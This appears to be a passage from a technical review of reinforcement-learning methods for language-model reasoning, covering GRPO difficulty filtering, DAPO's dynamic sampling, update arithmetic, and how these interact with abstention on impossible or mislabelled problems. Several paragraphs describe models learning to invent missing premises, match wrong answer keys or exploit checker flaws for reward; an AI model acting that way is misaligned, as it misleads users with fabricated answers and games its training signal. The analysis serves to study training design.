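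The measured gains are mostly small. In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025), filtering or ordering the problems in advance improved on plain GRPO by at most 2.1%. In the sample-difficulty experiments, training only on problems with mixed results scored half a point to one point higher than training on the full set. *Learning-Zone Energy* (2026) reports that removing never-solved problems raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score from 32.6% to 34.1% but lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's from 47.5% to 46.5%. Its text nevertheless describes all such filters as slight improvements.

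INTELLECT-2 reports a much larger effect. Training rewards barely rose on the original problems and rose substantially on the filtered ones. But the two sets contain different problems, and reward can't rise on a problem the model already solves every time, so part of the difference comes from what was in each set rather than from better learning.

### Dynamic sampling

Dynamic sampling does not need a success rate measured in advance, because it uses the groups that training produces anyway. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced it in this form:

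1. The training program draws a batch of problems, and the model writes 16 answers to each.
2. The checker scores the answers.
3. The program discards every group in which all or none of the answers are correct, and adds the other groups to a buffer.
4. If the buffer does not yet hold a full batch, the program draws more problems without updating the model. Once the buffer is full, it calculates the advantages and updates the model.

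A discarded problem stays in the training set. If the model fails it now and solves it occasionally a few hundred steps later, the problem starts to contribute to training.

DAPO trained Qwen2.5-32B with batches of 512 problems and added its changes to GRPO one at a time. The score on the 2024 AIME rose from 30% to 42% with the first four changes, then to 50% when dynamic sampling was added. That was the largest single gain, but each gain seems to be based on one training run, and the gain from dynamic sampling may have depended on its being added last.

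Other results are less clear. In *Olmo 3*, a version of dynamic sampling called active sampling kept every batch full of useful groups and made the training loss much less variable. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), dynamic sampling raised the quantity that training maximizes but did not improve accuracy. The paper's explanation is that dynamic sampling can remove a problem's correct answers and leave only inferior ones. But DAPO keeps or discards each group as a whole, so either the experiment used a different procedure or the result has another cause.

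*Buffer Matters* (2026) reports the opposite result. A run with Qwen3-8B collapsed after 150 steps when the batch included all-wrong groups, and the paper attributes the collapse to the "zero-advantage" answers. A group with zero advantages cannot enlarge the gradient by itself, but it takes a place that a useful group could have filled, which makes the average noisier.

As the model improves, more groups are all correct, and filling a batch takes longer. To reduce this delay, *MiMo* (2025) moved problems that the model solved every time to a separate pool and drew from that pool 10% of the time. Deleting them permanently had made training unstable.

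### What the extra sampling costs

If a share $m$ of groups is mixed, the program must sample $1/m$ groups on average for each one it keeps. Zhang and colleagues give this formula for all-failed groups alone. These made up more than 35% of groups in their runs, so discarding them would require at least 1.5 times as much sampling. In the tool-use runs where only 20% of prompts gave a signal, the factor would be 5. According to *Olmo 3*, DAPO samples three times the number of problems in a batch.

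In Bay and Yearick's simulation, dynamic sampling needed 3.5 times as many samples. It raised the pass rate on the hardest quarter of problems in fewer steps than GRPO or Dr. GRPO did, but each step required more samples. The extra samples were concentrated on very easy and very hard problems, which suggests that the simulation redrew the same problem until its group contained both correct and incorrect answers, whereas DAPO moves on to other problems.

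Generating answers usually takes more computing power than any other part of training. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took about five times as much computing power for generating answers as for updating the model, and the 7-billion-parameter version took about 14 times as much. Dynamic sampling generates extra answers, but DAPO reports that it reached the same performance sooner because it needed fewer steps. The paper also argues that additional shorter answers add little delay in a system that waits for the longest answer in each batch.

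*Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* proposes predicting each problem's success rate and skipping those with rates near 0 or 1 before the model generates any responses. This avoids generating groups that would be discarded, but a wrong prediction can exclude a useful problem.

### The same update per answer

Discarding unanimous groups changes the size of each update, but not the average direction in which the rewards push the model. Let $g$ be the update that the rewards produce from one group, on a problem drawn at random. A unanimous group contributes zero, so

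$$\mathbb{E}[g] = P(\text{mixed})\;\mathbb{E}[g \mid \text{mixed}].$$

Plain GRPO averages over all the groups in a batch, and its expected update is $\mathbb{E}[g]$. Dynamic sampling averages over mixed groups only, so its expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}[g \mid \text{mixed}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[g]}{P(\text{mixed})}.$$

The number of answers sampled per step also grows by a factor of $1/P(\text{mixed})$. The two factors cancel, so the expected update per sampled answer stays the same. At the Big-Math pass rates, 56% of groups of eight would be mixed, so each step's update would be 1.8 times as large and require 1.8 times as many answers. Che and colleagues prove this identity for every mixture of problems.

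DAPO's filtering does not change the balance between problems, because the groups it discards would have contributed nothing under plain GRPO either, and the contributions of the remaining groups all grow by the same factor. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes the common criticism that discarding very hard and very easy problems biases training toward those of medium difficulty. Medium problems do make up more of the batch after filtering, but their contribution relative to other problems stays the same. It would change only if the program redrew the same problem until its group contained both correct and incorrect answers.

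The balance also shifts when a filter discards mixed groups. In *Online Difficulty Filtering*, a 7-billion-parameter model did best when it trained only on problems with success rates between 30% and 70%, with gains of 3% on AIME and 5% on AMC. In a group of eight, that range means three to five correct answers. A problem with a 5% pass rate produces a mixed group 34% of the time but a group in that range less than 1% of the time, so the filter would discard nearly everything the model could learn from its rare successes on that problem.

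In practice, the optimizer and the way advantages are normalized can both reduce how much filtering enlarges the update. DAPO uses AdamW, which rescales gradients according to their recent size and so cancels much of the enlargement. The remaining benefit is a less noisy average, since a full batch of mixed groups contains more information than one in which some groups have zero advantages. Mistral divides advantages by their standard deviation over the batch, which is larger when the zeros are left out. If a share $m$ of groups is mixed, the update per step then grows by roughly $1/\sqrt m$ instead of $1/m$, and each sampled answer contributes somewhat less than before.

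### A weaker KL penalty and the collapse into abstention

The KL penalty does not grow with the rewards. Training applies it once per step, however many groups the program had to sample. Writing $K$ for the gradient of the penalty and $\beta$ for its strength, the expected updates are

$$\text{plain: } \mathbb{E}[g] - \beta K, \qquad \text{dynamic sampling: } \frac{\mathbb{E}[g]}{P(\text{mixed})} - \beta K.$$

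Relative to the rewards, the penalty falls to $P(\text{mixed})$ times its former strength. That is a little over half when 56% of groups are mixed, and a fifth when 20% are. A developer could compensate by raising $\beta$. DAPO and Magistral omit the penalty, so this matters only for systems that combine dynamic sampling with a version of GRPO that keeps it.

The identity also explains why dynamic sampling cannot get a model to answer again once it has begun to abstain from everything. Under a three-way reward, eight abstentions all score 0, so the program discards that group and keeps only groups with at least one answer. This filtering does not change the average direction of the update. If answers lose points on average, the kept groups continue to push the model toward abstaining.

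Filtering makes the collapse happen in fewer training steps. It keeps every group in the batch pushing toward abstention at full strength, whereas without it the push fades as answers become rare, because most groups contain only abstentions. Che and colleagues calculate that, once answers are rare, the average loss shrinks exponentially with the number of steps under filtering, compared with roughly $1/t$ for standardized GRPO alone. Filtering doesn't change the speed of the collapse per sampled response, because each step requires more samples. When the model answers 1% of the time, the program has to sample about 13 groups of eight for each one it keeps, and at 0.1% it needs about 125.

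They confirmed the identity by calculating every possible group outcome exactly. They could not run a comparison on data from a real model because so many groups were unanimous from the first step that the program used up its sampling budget.

### Does filtering teach a model that every problem has an answer?

A filter that removes problems a model never solves cannot distinguish those that are too hard for the model from those that are impossible. *MARS* (2025) excludes questions with no correct attempts because they may be ambiguous or lack a definite solution, and *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) gives similar reasons for excluding problems that a strong model always fails.

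*Closing the Data Loop* (2026) goes further and calls such problems unsolvable. It filtered a dataset for training models by imitation from 815,300 problems to 459,600 by removing those that Qwen3-30B-A3B failed five times in a row. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time would still fail it five times in a row about a third of the time, so Qwen3-30B-A3B could probably have solved many of the removed problems with more attempts.

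Mistral also removed problems as probably mislabelled when most of the stronger model's attempts agreed on an answer that differed from the answer key. A filter that uses only the pass rate can keep a problem with a wrong key if the model sometimes gives the same wrong answer.

Apart from these cases, a filter that requires at least one success leaves only problems with an answer the model can find. This arguably teaches the model to presume that every problem is solvable. During training, the model never meets a question where the right response is to point out a missing fact. Checking whether a problem makes sense never raises the reward, and it uses tokens the model may need to finish. Training discourages any response that ends in "this cannot be solved" because that conclusion is always wrong. The model could learn to invent whatever assumption produces an answer, as the models did on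 questions with a missing premise.

The removed problems would not have taught the model anything different. With a right-or-wrong reward, an impossible problem gives no signal, even when the model rightly refuses it. By the identity above, removing such problems does not change the expected update per sampled answer on the rest. A model trained on the unfiltered set would learn the same presumption, but more slowly per step, because part of each batch would contribute nothing. The model learns this presumption because refusing is not rewarded, with or without filtering.

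This reply is convincing for plain GRPO because impossible problems produce no update there. Adding a KL penalty makes them produce an update that pulls the model back toward its starting point, so leaving them in the training set could help preserve any habit the starting model had of refusing similar questions. PPO is another exception, because its value network can give failed guesses a negative advantage even when every attempt fails.

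However, when the checker is imperfect, filtering can make a model less inclined to guess. If the checker occasionally accepts a wrong answer to an impossible problem, a model trained on that problem learns to guess there, and removing the problem prevents this.

The filtering experiments measured rewards, stability and accuracy, not refusals on unanswerable questions, so they do not settle the argument. Shi and colleagues compared training on solvable problems alone with training on a mixture that rewarded refusing the unanswerable ones. They did not include a third model that trains on the same unanswerable problems but earns nothing for refusing. If the reply is right, this model should refuse about as rarely as the one trained on solvable problems alone, provided both see the same number of solvable problems and neither has a KL penalty. If it refuses noticeably more often, exposure to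 impossible problems matters even without a reward for refusing.

The question doesn't apply to the Olmo 3 filters in the table, which removed only easy problems and so left any impossible ones in the data.

### When a filter removes the lesson

When abstention earns a reward, filtering problems by their share of correct answers can remove useful ones. Under a three-way reward, which scores correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers differently, an impossible problem can teach a model to abstain if the model already does so occasionally. But the filter will already have removed that problem, because the model got 0 out of 16 attempts right.

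Training can still reward abstention on the problems that remain after filtering, which makes the damage from filtering easy to miss. With TruthRL's reward, the model learns to abstain on problems it solves less than half the time, but it can sometimes solve each of these, so it gets no practice on questions where abstaining is always right. KARL's reward favours abstaining only when no answer in the group is correct. If one of the eight responses in a group is an abstention, the other seven are all wrong 21% of the time at a pass rate of 20%, and less than 1% of the time at 50%. A filter that keeps problems with pass rates between 20% and 80% therefore removes most of the groups in which KARL's reward would favour abstaining.

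A difficulty filter can also discard problems that are labeled as unanswerable and added to teach a model to abstain. If a developer counts refusal as the correct response, the measured success rate on these problems is the model's refusal rate. A model that refuses 1% of the time will have no successes in 16 attempts on about 85% of them, and the filter will discard those as too hard. The less the model abstains before training, the more of these problems the filter removes.

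Dynamic sampling can do the same damage during training, depending on how the program identifies useless groups. DAPO's rule counts correct answers. A group with seven wrong answers and one abstention has none, so the program discards it even though the rewards differ and training would have reinforced the abstention. Mistral's rule discards a group only if all its rewards are equal, so it would keep this one. The two rules discard the same groups under a right-or-wrong reward, so a developer who adds a reward for abstention to an existing system may not notice the difference.

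Difficulty filtering can also weaken training with confidence rewards. RLCR teaches low confidence most directly on problems where every answer is wrong, and a pass-rate filter removes those problems first. To keep problems that teach abstention or low confidence, a developer can apply the difficulty filter only to problems known to have an answer, and discard a group during training only when every response receives the same total reward, including any credit for abstention or confidence.

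## Recovering a signal from groups that all fail or all succeed

Dynamic sampling discards unanimous groups. Other methods keep those problems and get an update from them by changing the problem itself, the answers in the group, or the number that training subtracts from each reward. Several of these methods work well on out-of-reach problems, but on impossible ones some only add noise and others can teach the model a false solution.

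### Starting partway through a solution

Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, gives the model the beginning of a correct solution and lets it write the rest. The model finishes correctly more often when the given part is longer, so a group that would have contained only failures now contains some successes too, and GRPO computes advantages as usual.

The method, AdaPrefix-GRPO, checks the success rate every ten steps and adjusts the length of the given parts to keep that rate near 50%. Harder problems get slightly longer given parts. Training changes only the probabilities of tokens the model wrote itself, so the model doesn't learn to copy the given text. In the last fifth of the run, the given parts shrink to nothing.

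Beliaev trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 6,800 hard mathematics problems, using groups of eight and mean-centred advantages. The model then solved 48.2% of 1,000 similar held-out problems without any help. Ordinary GRPO with the same training compute reached 30.1%, and a version that fixed the lengths before training reached 36.2%. The gain over GRPO was 22 points for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 9 points for a 4-billion-parameter one.

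AdaPrefix-GRPO has the model write only the end of each solution, so it went through the data about twice in the time GRPO took to go through it once. The extra training doesn't explain the gain, because GRPO stayed far behind even when it ran for as many steps.

A target of 50% gave the best score, but targets from 37.5% to 62.5% scored within the margin of error. Dividing by the standard deviation lowered the score to 44.1% in a single run. A change in the balance between problems is unlikely to explain the drop, because the method keeps most groups fairly close to an even split, where the division mainly makes the update larger.

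### Withdrawing hints

Zhu and Han applied a similar idea to the 147 problems that Qwen3-1.7B had failed in all 64 attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a step-by-step solution to each, and the prompt included the first steps as a hint. The table gives the share of problems with at least one success in eight attempts, before any training.

| Share of the solution shown | Problems with a success |
|---|---|
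| None | 2.2% |
| 25% | 34.0% |
| 50% | 53.6% |
| 75% | 72.3% |
| All | 85.4% |

During training, the program shows the model a random number of steps as hints, from zero up to a limit for each problem. If at least half the attempts succeed with fewer steps than the limit, that smaller number becomes the new limit. The limit never rises, so the model works without hints more and more often.

Training on 128 of these problems gave an average of 47.3% on nine benchmarks, compared with 44.3% for GRPO on the full set of 2,000. But to find those 128, the model first had to attempt each of the 2,000 problems 64 times. Supervised training on DeepSeek-V3.2's written solutions to the same 128 problems reached only 39.8%, so most of the gain came from the model's own attempts rather than from imitation.

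Both methods need a solution that reaches the answer in the key. Zhu and Han dropped the 11 problems on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did not match the key, which would also remove most problems with a wrong key. But if the supplied solution contains the same mistake as the key, the model starts partway through a faulty argument and earns a reward for completing it. With ordinary GRPO, the model would probably have learned nothing from that problem. If a question is missing a premise, its solution would have to include an invented one, and the model would learn to reason from it.

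*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated faulty solutions on artificial problems that required a series of decisions. The solutions were wrong about three of the eight hard types of decision. Training directly on them reached 12.8% accuracy on hard test problems. Showing the model the full solution during training was worse, because the model learned to copy the answer and its accuracy fell to chance (1%) when the solution was removed.

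Their own method reached 99.5%. It reveals another piece of the solution only after the model has failed without it, and keeps a hinted answer only if it scores higher than every unhinted one. The model then trains on that answer as a response to the original problem, without the hint. Qwen2.5-3B trained this way averaged 26.8% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 19.7% when trained with GRPO.

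Without the comparison of scores, accuracy in the simulation fell back to about the level of training on the faulty solutions. The comparison relies on the checker, so it protects against bad solutions but not against errors in the answer key.

### Building new problems from hard ones

Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MagicBeanStalk*, leave hard problems out of training and use them as templates for new ones. They started with about 78,000 mathematics problems. On 88% of these, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b either succeeded in all eight attempts or failed in all eight. It always solved most of that 88%, and the problems it never solved made up 6.3% of the full set.

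A stronger model solves a hard problem, splits it into simpler subproblems and writes harder variants of the simplest ones. It then combines the variants into a new problem that requires similar reasoning. The method keeps the new problem only if gpt-oss-120b solves it in one to seven of eight attempts.

Training on these problems raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 61.2% to 69.8%. Training on all the original problems gave 62.3%, but training on only the suitable ones gave 67.0%, so new problems account for less than a third of the gain. These tests had a limit of about 16,000 tokens. With twice that limit, the untrained model scored 75.9% and the trained one 77.4%, which suggests that much of the improvement came from finishing sooner.

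Lu and colleagues discard a hard problem if none of several strong models reaches the listed answer. This removes many impossible problems, but their method can also create them. When three other models checked 150 of the new mathematics problems, all three rejected the listed answer to 8% of them. As with any filter based on pass rates, a problem with a wrong listed answer can survive if gpt-oss-120b sometimes makes the same mistake.

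### Adding wrong answers to all-correct groups

Yang, Wang and colleagues asked the model to write incorrect solutions to problems it always solves, and they included two in each group of eight. With six correct answers and two wrong ones, standardizing the rewards gives each correct answer +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73.

This raised the average score across eight benchmarks from 28.9% with ordinary GRPO to 31.5% for Qwen3-1.7B, and from 38.7% to 41.2% for Qwen3-4B. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained less than a percentage point.

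The text of the wrong answers affects the results. When the wrong answers were instead correct solutions with only the final number changed, the averages fell to 27.7% and 33.4%, below ordinary GRPO. Every token in such an answer gets an advantage of −1.73, so training discourages the sound reasoning along with the false number.

They also tried adding zeros to the list of rewards without adding any answers. With $k$ extra zeros in a group of eight correct answers, each correct answer gets an advantage of $\sqrt{k/8}$, using the standard deviation that divides by the number of rewards. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, which scored 35.8% before training.

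| Extra zeros | Advantage of each correct answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary GRPO) | 0 | 38.7% |
| 1 | +0.35 | 36.6% |
| 2 | +0.50 | 32.9% |
| 3 | +0.61 | 35.9% |
| 8 | +1.00 | 32.4% |

A larger advantage did not produce a better model. Adding two zero rewards gives the correct answers nearly the same advantage as adding two deliberately wrong solutions, but the model scored 32.9% with the zeros and 41.2% with the wrong solutions. The zeros have no text for training to push away from, so the update only reinforces whichever correct answers the model happened to write. Near a pass rate of 100%, these updates almost cancel on average, leaving mostly noise. Extra zeros did not always hurt, since adding three raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 28.9% to 30.7%.

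If every response to an impossible problem is marked correct, the model must have matched a wrong answer key or exploited a flaw in the checker each time. The "wrong" solutions added to that group might then include the true answer or an honest attempt, and training would push the model away from them.

### A fixed reference instead of the group average

In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) subtract 0.5 from every reward instead of the group average, then double the result. A correct answer gets +1 and a wrong one gets −1, whatever else is in the group. They compared this with standardized advantages by training Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K for 200 steps.

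| Test | Standardized | Fixed reference |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, groups of four | 28.4% | 73.8% |
| GSM8K, groups of eight | 81.7% | 85.8% |
| MATH-500, groups of eight | 32.3% | 29.3% |

The untrained model scored 25.5% on GSM8K in this test, but 81.4% on 200 sampled questions in another test that allowed 512 tokens. The two trained models scored 85.3% and 93.2% on the same sample. The untrained model could evidently solve most of the questions already, so much of the 45-point gap with groups of four probably comes from learning to answer in the required format or length.

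A fixed reference also adds less than it seems to. Like any baseline that doesn't depend on the answer, it leaves the average update at $\nabla p$. With a reference of 0.5 and no doubling, all-failed groups contribute

$$(1-p)^G \times (-0.5) \times \left(-\frac{\nabla p}{1-p}\right) = 0.5\,(1-p)^{G-1}\,\nabla p.$$

With a fixed reference, a pass rate of 5% and groups of eight, 35% of the average update comes from groups that all fail or all succeed. Mean-centring gives nearly the same average update, but all of it comes from mixed groups. The fixed reference therefore spreads the signal over more groups without adding much to it.

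This can still help when each update uses few groups. Nie and colleagues used four groups per step, and in one standardized run, 69% of groups either all failed or all succeeded. If those groups were spread at random, about 23% of steps had no reward signal. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports that, as the theory predicts, fixed references of 0 and 1 gave about the same single-attempt accuracy on science questions as the group average.

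### Eight failures, each pushed down

Suppose a problem is impossible, and the model answers 12 half the time, 15 a quarter of the time and "I don't know" the rest of the time. All three responses score 0. One group of eight contains four 12s, one 15 and three abstentions. With a fixed reference of 0.5, each response has an advantage of −0.5, so training penalizes all eight equally, including the abstentions.

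The probabilities still have to sum to 1, so something must gain, and the advantages don't determine what. In a simple model with one parameter per response, the parameter for response $i$ changes by

$$-0.5\,\eta\left(\frac{n_i}{8} - \pi_i\right),$$

where $n_i$ is how often the response appeared in the group, $\pi_i$ is its probability and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The answer 12 appeared exactly as often as expected, so its probability stays the same. The answer 15 appeared less often than expected and gains. Abstaining appeared more often and loses, although it was the best response.

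A group with three 15s and one abstention would have the opposite effect. Over many groups the changes cancel, because $\nabla p$ is zero when no response can succeed. The fixed reference therefore does not train the model to abstain rather than guess. In a real language model, the shared parameters also affect where the probability goes, and it may move to another wrong answer similar to those already tried.

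The correct answer to an out-of-reach problem becomes more likely on average, but only in proportion to its tiny probability. Nie and colleagues saw no improvement in Qwen3.5-2B, the weakest model they tried, which stayed at 17.4%.

### Different advantages for different tokens

Some methods also vary the size of the update from token to token within an answer. *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) introduced RL-ZVP, which reinforces answers in all-correct groups and penalizes answers in all-failed ones. The strength of the adjustment at each token depends on the token's entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was about what to write next. For mixed groups, RL-ZVP uses GRPO's formula. In tests with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, its accuracy on mathematics benchmarks was up to 8.6 points higher than GRPO's.

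Entropy measures the model's uncertainty, not whether the token it chose was a mistake. It depends only on the text before that token, so if entropy alone determines how strongly each token is penalized, the updates on an impossible problem still cancel on average, as they do with a fixed reference. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) criticizes entropy as a guide to correctness and replaces it with another token-level measure. When training used only unanimous groups, the new measure led to scores 3.2% higher than RL-ZVP's on average.

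*EP-GRPO* instead compares the current model with the starting model. In an all-failed group, it penalizes tokens that have become more likely since training began and reinforces those that have become less likely. Apart from a normalization step, this is the same update as a KL penalty, which pulls the model back toward its starting point, so on an impossible problem it helps only if the original model tended to abstain. In an all-correct group, the signs reverse and the update pushes the model further from its starting point.

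Qwen2.5-3B averaged 22.9% accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks when trained with EP-GRPO, compared with 18.1% with GRPO. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the averages were 30.3% and 27.1%. EP-GRPO also changes the advantages in mixed groups, so not all of the improvement comes from groups that all fail or all succeed.

Another method, LENS, penalizes a wrong answer more when the model is more confident in it, according to *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026). On an impossible problem, this consistently weakens the most confident guesses first. But an abstention scored 0 counts as a wrong answer, so a model that confidently declines to answer would get one of the larger penalties.

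### Out of reach or impossible?

None of these methods can distinguish a problem that is too hard for the model from an impossible one by the scores alone. A model can also score eight zeros because it ran out of tokens. When Lu and colleagues raised the token limit from about 16,000 to 64,000, the share of problems that gpt-oss-120b never solved fell from 33.1% to 10.6% in one part of their collection.

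Methods that supply a solution add outside information, but they assume that the problem has an answer and that the answer key is correct. A model trained this way learns to keep working until it reaches the listed answer.

Supplied solutions could still help a developer find faulty problems. If the model fails even when shown the full solution, the problem or its key may be wrong. This is a reason for a person to check the problem, but it isn't proof. In Zhu and Han's test, the model failed all eight attempts on about 21 of the 147 problems with the full solution shown, and DeepSeek-V3.2's solution had matched the key on at least ten of those.
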